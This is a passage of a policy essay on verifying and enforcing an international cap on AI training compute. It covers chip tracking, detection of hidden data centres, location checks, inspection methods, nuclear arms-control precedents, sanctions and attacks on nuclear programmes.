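No inspectorate could supervise every machine capable of that. Such a limit would also cover research unrelated to superintelligence, since universities and hospitals train models of that size. Barnett accepts that limits on computing power would probably become infeasible at some point if progress never stopped, and gives the example of a dangerous model that anyone could train on a single consumer graphics card.

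To address training across many sites, he suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters or reducing the number of chips they may hold. Limiting memory is sensible because a large model needs a lot of it. But Pluralis-8B was trained with each machine holding only a piece of the model, which avoids part of that difficulty. A lower limit on cluster size would also mean more owners to register and inspect.

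### Restricting research

Supporters of a long halt therefore want to slow the research too. The draft treaty bans work on more efficient training, and Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would need some restriction like this. He would track the leading researchers and interview them regularly. He points out that few people can advance the state of the art, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme unnoticed.

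The research ban is the weakest part of the plan. Researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and a government unwilling to open its military data centres would be unlikely to open its classified research programmes. An improvement to training can be a short piece of mathematics that other researchers may guess once they know it exists. If Epoch AI is right that better data accounts for most of the progress, the ban would have to cover much ordinary work on collecting and cleaning text. Interviewing human researchers would achieve little once AI models can do the research themselves.

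### How far a shortage of chips slows research

A cap might slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas work only at large scale. Teaching a model to reason step by step would probably have achieved nothing with the small models of 2019, so tests on those models could not have shown its value.

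*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models with older and newer designs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than its predecessor in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16, and its advantage kept growing with the size of the run. Switching to transformers and better balancing model size with training data accounted for nearly all the measured progress. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress might bring only a twentyfold gain, about 1.35-fold a year.

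If that is right, the usual estimates overstate how fast methods would improve under a cap. Researchers made those estimates while training runs were growing fivefold a year, so part of the improvement they measured may have come from the larger runs. A developer limited to small runs would miss much of that gain.

But the draft treaty's limits are large compared with these experiments. The paper's results imply a rate of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP (the second row of the table above), which is still enough to defeat a fixed cap within six years. That figure is shaky, because the largest experiment used 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the rest. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some improvements work at any scale, and cites DeepSeek-V3 as an example of what a developer can do with limited hardware. Epoch AI's essay on software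 progress adds that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training runs, probably because of better data.

A shortage of chips would probably slow research substantially without stopping it. The effect would be strongest in a country with few chips of any kind. Thousands of researchers in the treaty's member states could still do unsupervised runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, which would be enough to test many ideas.

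### Accepting a delay

A government can also treat the cap as a way of buying time. The length of the delay depends on how far the dangerous computation exceeds what an evader can manage:

years of delay = ln(N) / ln(g)

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods, and an evader could secretly do 10^24, a thousandth as much. Better software would bring the model within the evader's reach in 6.3 years if it cut the computing needed threefold each year, in 3.9 years at sixfold and in 2.3 years at twentyfold. If scarce chips slowed that progress to 2.2-fold a year, the delay would be nearly nine years. Better or more plentiful hardware would shorten all of these delays.

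The 10^27 figure is invented, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A delay of a few years would satisfy the officials who run export controls, but it would do much less for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which might have to last for decades.

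## How inspectors could check compliance

Inspectors enforcing a compute cap would have to find undeclared chips and check what the declared ones are doing. A government that wanted to cheat could exploit whichever task the inspectors did worse. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore judge a system of checks by its weakest part. They describe six largely independent methods. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are available now, but nobody knows how much they would catch. Security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use could give firmer proof, but cheats will probably be able to get round all three until engineers have done much more work on them.

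### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to count, because so few factories make them. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at TSMC and follow the chip through packaging and testing to a declared data centre. Memory makers' sales would give inspectors a second count. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a chipmaker that bought 5 million stacks and declared 900,000 chips would have to explain what happened to the other 500,000 stacks.

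A manufacturer could hide working chips by reporting them as factory rejects. If 65 percent of the chips on a wafer work but the manufacturer reports 60 percent, then at 63 chips per wafer it would have about 3,150 unregistered working chips for every 1,000 wafers. Inspectors would have to test the rejects or watch workers destroy them.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with AI risk, think investigators could trace much of the remainder. That would still leave roughly a million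 chips unaccounted for.

Inspectors also can't locate a chip from its owner's name. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers about 15 percent of the chips, though Epoch looked only for large sites. Even a register that missed 1 percent of the chips would miss 202,000. If those were H100s in one place, running at a realistic 40 percent of full speed, they could pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in under four hours.

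If inspectors controlled the factories, a hidden stock of chips could not grow and would shrink as the chips wore out. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers can spread a training run over many small sites.

Customs and sales records can help inspectors trace chips already in circulation. Investigators have compared countries' trade figures and checked a buyer's orders against its electricity supply. C4ADS mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. But a government that hides chips it already owns leaves fewer such records.

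### Finding hidden data centres

A large cluster uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which ends up as heat. An H100 and its share of the server draw about one kilowatt.

| H100s | Power | American homes using as much | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 80 | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 800 | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 8,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
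| 100,000 | 100 MW | 80,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

(The times assume that the chips run at 40 percent of full speed.)

Satellites can best recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site looks unusual. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units, a kind found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

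In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 MW as the point where detection starts to fail, but they warn that the figure comes from this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same size, and inspectors need the host country's help to see them. A data centre draws almost the same power day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

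A sizeable training run can draw too little power to stand out. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is an average of 0.15 MW, about as much as 125 American homes use. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, so by the usual formula its training took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a third of the draft treaty's cap.

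All this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and American officials have counted 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A government could pass off 100,000 AI chips as a mine, or put them in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide.

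Newer chips make the problem worse because they do more computation with the same energy, and heat and power reveal only energy use. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100 for roughly 1.4 times the power, so a 10 MW site full of B200s could do as much arithmetic as about 16,000 H100s.

Whether any of this defeats a cap depends on where governments set it. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach that, so inspectors could at first rely largely on satellites to find it. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, two years later the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 11 months. The cluster would reach the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in three days, so inspectors would have to find it before then.

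### Informants, intelligence and published models

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might talk. If each of n employees independently has a chance p of reporting the project in a given year, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each employee independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent for a hundred employees and just under 10 percent for ten. Both figures are probably too high for a state project, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten them. Interviews with staff have the same weakness. They can expose contradictions, but Baker and colleagues note that their value depends on how well the accomplices lie.

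The United States may soon pay people who report chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their information. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. After passing the Senate, the bill went to the House of Representatives.

Intelligence agencies can investigate a country without its permission, and they discovered North Korea's centrifuge purchases. But an agency that has bribed an official or broken into a network can rarely show its evidence to other governments, so those governments must take the accusation on trust.

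Researchers have also found a way to look in a finished model for evidence of which generation of chip was used to develop it. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) looked for traces of the random numbers that a developer puts in a model before training, whose patterns differ slightly between chip generations. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. The companies' earlier models matched an older generation.

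The match shows which chips created the starting values. It supports but does not prove the claim that Blackwell chips were also used for training. It also doesn't show where the chips were, and Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad when they released these models. The method works without anyone's cooperation, but only on published weights. A developer who knows about it could evade it by generating the starting values on a different chip.

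### Methods for declared chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use several methods to check what the chips are doing.

| Method | What it proves | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | The chips are there, and are off if they should be | Available now | Size and layout of the site |
| Location check | A chip is within a certain distance of a server | Basic software exists, but secure hardware does not | The chip's rough location |
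| Signed records of use | The chip ran the declared software | Needs years of work | Model, data and code, unless encrypted |
| Network monitoring | Traffic between chips fits the declared job | Needs development, perhaps under two years for one design | Model, data and code, unless a sealed device does the analysis |
| Limits on links | The chips cannot efficiently join a larger cluster | Small changes to existing equipment | Very little |
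| Re-running samples | The developer trained the model as declared | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust | Model, data and code |

Scher and Thiergart think countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if they were determined enough. Most of the methods they studied need years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can already count chips and install cameras, for example, but a country would have to let a rival's officials into the building.

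### Location checks

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second, so:

greatest possible distance = 200,000 km/s × reply time / 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because ordinary network congestion also causes delay. The method is also less useful near a border, since a chip in northern Vietnam may be as close to the server as one in southern China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found timing the most promising of the approaches it compared.

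Smugglers allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers, but they could not move a key inside the chip that way. If someone extracted the key, however, another device could use it to respond from the approved address. A smuggler could also leave the chip offline and claim that it had broken. If 3 percent of 100,000 exported chips broke down each year, officials would have to account for 3,000 chips that had stopped responding. Inspectors would still have to visit in person to check whether missing chips had broken or been smuggled.

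Chipmakers and politicians disagree about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives told him, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found location signals cheaper than inspections or company declarations. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) introduces the center's research. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports a bill to require location checks and points out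 that the bill would let chipmakers use any feasible mechanism in software, firmware or hardware.

Opponents think the checks would also create a security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for American officials to listen to calls. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone used it. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia over claims that its chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown. A check that only reports location is much less dangerous than a remote off switch, but a foreign buyer can't easily confirm which one a chip contains.

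### What the law requires so far

By early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make exporters install location checks. A committee version of March 2026 allowed a year and let the department accept periodic audits instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first, though surprise visits would answer that objection.

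Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes a bill that would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. When the article was written, the bill had received the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill.

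On 30 November, Nvidia said that some overseas cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports what chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software already covers more than 100,000 processors, or about half a percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count.

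No two governments are publicly known to have used any of the chip-based methods on each other. American export officers do visit foreign buyers, as they did with Megaspeed, but there are very few officers and they need the host country's consent.

### Signed records of what a chip has done

Many AI chips already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could save traces of the chip's work and sign them with the chip's key. A related feature, Confidential Computing, keeps data encrypted and lets only an agreed program use it. An inspector could use it to test a developer's model and learn whether the model passed without seeing the weights.

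The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of private testing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. All three cooperated, but a government under inspection might not. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. Each country would also have to trust the other's chips. American officials would need to know that Huawei had not built a way to forge the records, and Chinese officials would need the same assurance about Nvidia.

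Another idea is to build a meter into the chip. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits each hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand such circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so they would fit, but nobody has built a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature. The paper rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, including these meters, are the least mature.

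Foster plans to propose such a licence requirement in 2027. Unlike the Chip Security Act, it would let officials disable a smuggled chip as well as locate it.

### Monitoring and limiting the links between chips

Inspectors can learn a lot from the data that chips exchange during training. A network tap would copy this traffic, and a sealed computer would compare it with the job the developer declared. The sealed computer would hold some of the company's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to inspect its design and make sure that little more than the result of the comparison could leave it. Engineers could fit some taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

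A simpler approach is to make the outside connection too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could still carry the text the chips produce, since 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each is only 0.4 megabytes a second. Ordinary training of a model with 70 billion parameters would require sharing about 140 gigabytes of corrections at every step, which would take 39 hours at one megabyte a second.

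The limit on link speed is less effective against developers who use newer methods of training across distant sites. If they compressed the corrections a hundredfold, each exchange would take 23 minutes, which is tolerable if the sites work independently for long periods between exchanges. Even without any links to other groups, 128 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in less than eight months. Slow links would therefore help to enforce a high cap, but enforcing a low one would require much smaller groups of chips or a second method.

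### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors could also check a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and the data for each stretch. An inspector picks some stretches at random, runs them again from the saved weights, and sees whether the results match. If a fraction f of the stretches is false, k random checks find at least one with probability:

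1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of the stretches in a reported training run are false, inspectors who recompute 300 stretches at random will find at least one false one about 95 percent of the time. In a run of 10,000 stretches, this takes 3 percent of the original computation. If only one stretch is false, the same 300 checks will find it 3 percent of the time.

Two machines rarely produce exactly the same result, because they round numbers in a different order. Inspectors have to allow small differences, and a cheat may be able to hide something within them. Inspectors also need to see the weights, data and code, so Baker and colleagues propose small computing centres that both sides can guard, though none exists yet.

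### Accounting for every hour

Inspectors can confirm a declared job by re-running it, but that doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time. For that, inspectors would have to add up all the confirmed work and compare it with what the chips could have done. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed does about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If inspectors accounted for all but 1 percent of that, the remainder would be enough for twelve runs at the draft treaty's limit.

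To rule out even one run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 99.92 percent of the computing work. For a limit of 10^27 FLOP, about 20 percent would be enough. A developer could also understate how efficiently its chips run. If it claimed 40 percent of full speed and achieved 42, the undeclared work would be 62 times the draft's limit. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because smaller violations could disappear in the margin of error. Two thousand H100s running for three months would do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the draft's limit.

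Power meters could help inspectors detect training, because a chip that is training a model uses energy differently from an idle one. Software has identified training jobs with 95 percent accuracy on cooperative cloud systems, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it on users trying to hide their training. If the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary jobs, it would raise 500 false alarms for every 10,000 of those jobs.

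Koopmanschap and Barten propose that if inspectors can't be sure what a data centre is doing, its operator must switch it off. They say it is easy to check that a chip is off, and conclude that hidden chips are a bigger technical problem than declared ones. But their proposal depends on governments accepting the loss of very expensive services because a measurement was inconclusive.

### Comparison with nuclear inspections

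Nuclear inspectors can detect uranium and plutonium directly. Both give off radiation that identifies them, even inside some containers, and working with them leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later. A switched-off chip emits nothing distinctive, and if someone removes it before inspectors arrive, no residue shows that it was there.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, though, because each chip is a separate object that can carry its own serial number, while plutonium flows through a reprocessing plant's pipes as a liquid. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent can't rule out a loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

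The number of sites to inspect depends on the cap. The IAEA's inspectors spend about 14,000 days a year at 1,400 facilities, or ten days at each. At the same rate, inspecting every data centre above 10 MW would take between 3,350 and 13,250 days a year, which an agency of the IAEA's size could manage. Covering every data centre above 0.1 MW would take 100,000 to 300,000 days. The data centre counts behind these estimates date from 2023 and include many sites with no AI chips, but even a 0.1 MW site is six times the size of the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

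Baker's 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggested that preparation could reduce the problems of checking large-scale AI development to a level that nuclear negotiators had managed before. This would include developing private and affordable ways to check chips, and setting up an incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly in a crisis. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, Harack and colleagues also found that states could check several kinds of AI agreement if they invested in the methods first. Neither study shows that a system designed to monitor thousands of chips would detect a group of only sixteen.

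### How much uncertainty is acceptable

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, and they also had to decide how much checking was enough. Seismographs could detect most underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit some of the suspicious sites. They had once asked for 20 visits a year to Soviet territory but had reduced this to seven. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three and suspected that the Americans wanted the rest for spying.

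Science could not determine how many inspections to require. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a nuclear test. Seven random inspections would have a 14 percent chance of finding it, and three would have a 6 percent chance. Better instruments could reduce the number of unexplained tremors, but President Kennedy still had to judge what risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev and how many missed tests the United States could accept. He also needed two-thirds of the Senate to agree.

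The three governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the others' borders, and left underground tests legal. Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

Governments could make the same compromise and forbid only training runs too large to hide. With present methods, that would mean a cap nearer 10^27 FLOP than 10^24. They could check compliance with satellites, factory records and an inspectorate about the size of the IAEA's, but smaller runs would remain legal, including those that Scher and colleagues most want to stop.

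## Getting states to join, and responding to breaches

Only governments can punish a breach that inspectors report, and they may decide that punishing it would harm them more than the breach itself. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*, that a government thinking of cheating cares less about whether others will catch it than about how they will respond.

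If a government expects inspectors to catch 90 percent of breaches and other countries to punish only 20 percent of those caught, it expects an 18 percent chance of being punished for a breach (0.9 × 0.2). Perfect inspections would raise that only to 20 percent.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government hesitates to accuse treaty partners of cheating because it wants to protect negotiations. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, but stayed in the treaty until 2019.

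Patience can work when a state breaches a treaty. From 1983 the United States complained about a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The radar was unfinished and threatened nobody in the meantime, but within three days 10,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself, which is longer than it would take to pass the cap.

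### Why states refuse inspections

Rivals could avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing to limits and letting each other check compliance, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is mainly because an inspector who can detect cheating usually also learns other useful things, such as where to aim an attack.

They model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The first state gets some reward for complying and loses it if the other finds out. Over a short period, compliance pays if, roughly:

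[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon during the period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal that the cheat would lose, G is what the weapon would gain it, and k is the cost of trying. (A successful effort also ends the deal, because the other state then learns of the weapon.)

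With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, monitoring has to catch at least a third of unfinished secret efforts if each has a 10 percent chance of success per period. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, that share rises to seven-eighths. Better training methods would likewise raise the share that monitoring has to catch under a compute cap, because they let a cheater finish sooner.

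More intrusive inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. Past some point, that state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. The inspected state knows this, so it refuses to open up that far. No deal is possible if the least inspection that would reassure one state is more than the other can safely allow. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always find a level that satisfied both.

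Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a state resisting inspections because an enemy could exploit what inspectors saw. It had no banned weapons after the 1990s and had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow him. The obstruction convinced the United States that he was hiding weapons, and it invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without permission.

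The arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending, since rivals also disagree about what to limit. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, looks at another influence on arms control. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she finds that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

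Iran now makes a complaint similar to Saddam's. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear sites almost every day until June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, both of which followed IAEA findings. In November 2026 the US State Department offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran replied that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran also claims that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. These arguments are useful to a government with something to hide, but an innocent government could also make them.

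### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties of a technology make the trade-off worse. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to tell them apart. If the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, a close look reveals more secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this argument to AI, which has both properties. The same chips can train a forbidden model, run a bank's customer service or analyse spy satellite images, sometimes in the same building.

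*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control will probably fail for AI in general but has a better chance for superintelligence. If both countries believe a race would probably end in war or loss of control over the AI, they should accept more exposure than they would for an ordinary weapon.

Even the register of chips would be sensitive, because the draft treaty requires members to declare where their chips are and permits military strikes on data centres as a last resort. The declarations would therefore also serve as a list of targets. Inspectors might also learn how a company arranges its network, which developers guard closely, or get close to model weights that a rival would like to steal.

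Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a country whose press already reports on its affairs and whose sites belong to civilian companies with no military role. The United States partly fits that description, though some of its data centre owners also work for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. Chinese leaders control the press and keep much more information secret, so they would probably feel more exposed by inspections.

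Companies may also resist inspections to protect their trade secrets. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. He would inspect only the largest clusters. Secure ways of checking chips, like those Baker recommends, would ease these worries, but the sealed devices for reading network traffic are not ready yet.

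The level of the cap also affects how much inspections would reveal. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing bomb material, which happens in a few large plants, with a ban on assembling bombs, which could happen at any military base. Inspecting the plants reveals much less than inspecting the bases would. A cap near 10^27 FLOP resembles the ban on producing material, because satellites can find most of the sites big enough to break it quickly. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is more like the ban on assembly, because inspectors might need to enter any building that could hold a few hundred chips, including military ones. Few governments would agree to that.

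### What each country would gain by joining

The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted the most powerful countries least, because it let the five that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. A compute cap, by contrast, would restrict the leading AI producers most.

Critics of Gwern's proposal to regulate chip factories raised this difference in 2012. They argued that the treaty served the five nuclear powers well because it kept other countries from joining them and put no controls on what they already made. Many of the countries best able to build a bomb were American allies, and some took part in NATO's nuclear sharing, so they were protected without having to build their own. The critics said a limit on chips would hurt every country that accepted it, much as cuts in carbon emissions do. They thought the countries that made the chips would never agree, and that China would carry on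 even if the others did.

Defenders replied that experts had also expected nuclear weapons to spread to most countries that could build them. They thought chips would be easier to control because an evader would have to keep improving on the world's best designs rather than copy an old one, as if each new nuclear state had to build a far bigger bomb than any before it. They added that no rogue state had built even a hydrogen bomb.

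The last point is out of date. In 2017 North Korea tested what it called a hydrogen bomb, with an explosion far more powerful than its earlier ones. More importantly, the critics had asked why the leaders would stop, and the defenders instead explained why a small state could not overtake them in secret. The critics had the better argument on whether the leaders would stop.

Scher and colleagues think the leaders would stop for fear of extinction. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. Each country would therefore need the other, and everyone else, to stop too.

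A government whose rival has stopped faces the same gamble as the reckless ruler that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Scher and colleagues cite 10 percent as many experts' estimate of the risk of killing everyone. At that risk, the government should stop too if it thinks extinction would be more than nine times as bad as success would be good, as most people would. But if the rival carries on, stopping removes only part of the danger and lets the rival gain the benefits of success. So even two governments that fear extinction might race if neither could check whether the other had stopped. A government that puts the risk at 0.1 percent would need to think extinction more than 999 times as bad as success would be good to justify stopping, and may prefer to carry on even if its rival has stopped.

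Other countries would be easier to recruit, because most of them cannot train leading models anyway. Scher and colleagues propose offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for those that refuse. This resembles the help with reactors offered under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The offer's value would depend on the suppliers keeping their word, and the United States has changed its rules on who may buy AI chips almost every year since 2022.

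### Chip supplies, sanctions and the Security Council

Suppliers could refuse to sell chips to a country that broke the cap. This would hurt a country that imports chips, but slowly. If 3 percent of its chips failed each year, 86 percent would still work after five years. Suppliers could cut off chips already in use within days only if the chips were rented or needed a regular licence to keep running, and nobody has yet built the licensing feature into AI chips. China could also make its own chips.

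Economic sanctions are slow too, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, can retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of the rare-earth metals and magnets that American factories need. The two governments soon agreed a truce, which they have extended to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither would find it easy to keep up such a dispute for years over an undeclared data centre. Sanctions on a smaller country could be much heavier, though North Korea has endured them for two decades.

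The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The United States and China are permanent members, so neither could face UN sanctions for its own breach. Either could also protect a friendly country, as China did for North Korea in 1993. The Council also tends to learn of problems late. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026, 15 months after inspectors lost track of the country's enriched uranium.

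Negotiators once found a way round the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the UN lifted its sanctions on condition that they would return if a party to the deal complained, unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them off. Any permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. A treaty on computing power could copy this procedure, with penalties taking effect unless members agreed to waive them. But Russia and China declared the return of the Iranian sanctions invalid, and a voting rule cannot make a major power enforce a decision it rejects.

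### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times to delay or end them.

| Attack | Damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Reactor destroyed before it started | A larger, secret weapons programme |
| Israel bombs a Syrian reactor, 2007 | Reactor destroyed | Syria never rebuilt it |
| Stuxnet computer worm, Iran, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
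| Israel and the United States bomb Iran, June 2025 | Known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged | Inspectors lost track of the uranium, and a second war began in February 2026 |

France had supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor, and inspectors were monitoring it when Israel bombed it in 1981. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without a firm programme to build one, and that the attack persuaded Saddam to start one in secret. The attack also forced him to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, which took longer. Iraq was close to a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted its work, so the attack may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by some years while making Saddam more determined to build one.

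Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor is the best example in favor of using force. North Korea had helped build the reactor, Syria had no second site ready, and neither government wanted to admit that the reactor existed. Israel also kept quiet about the attack for years, which let Syria avoid retaliating.

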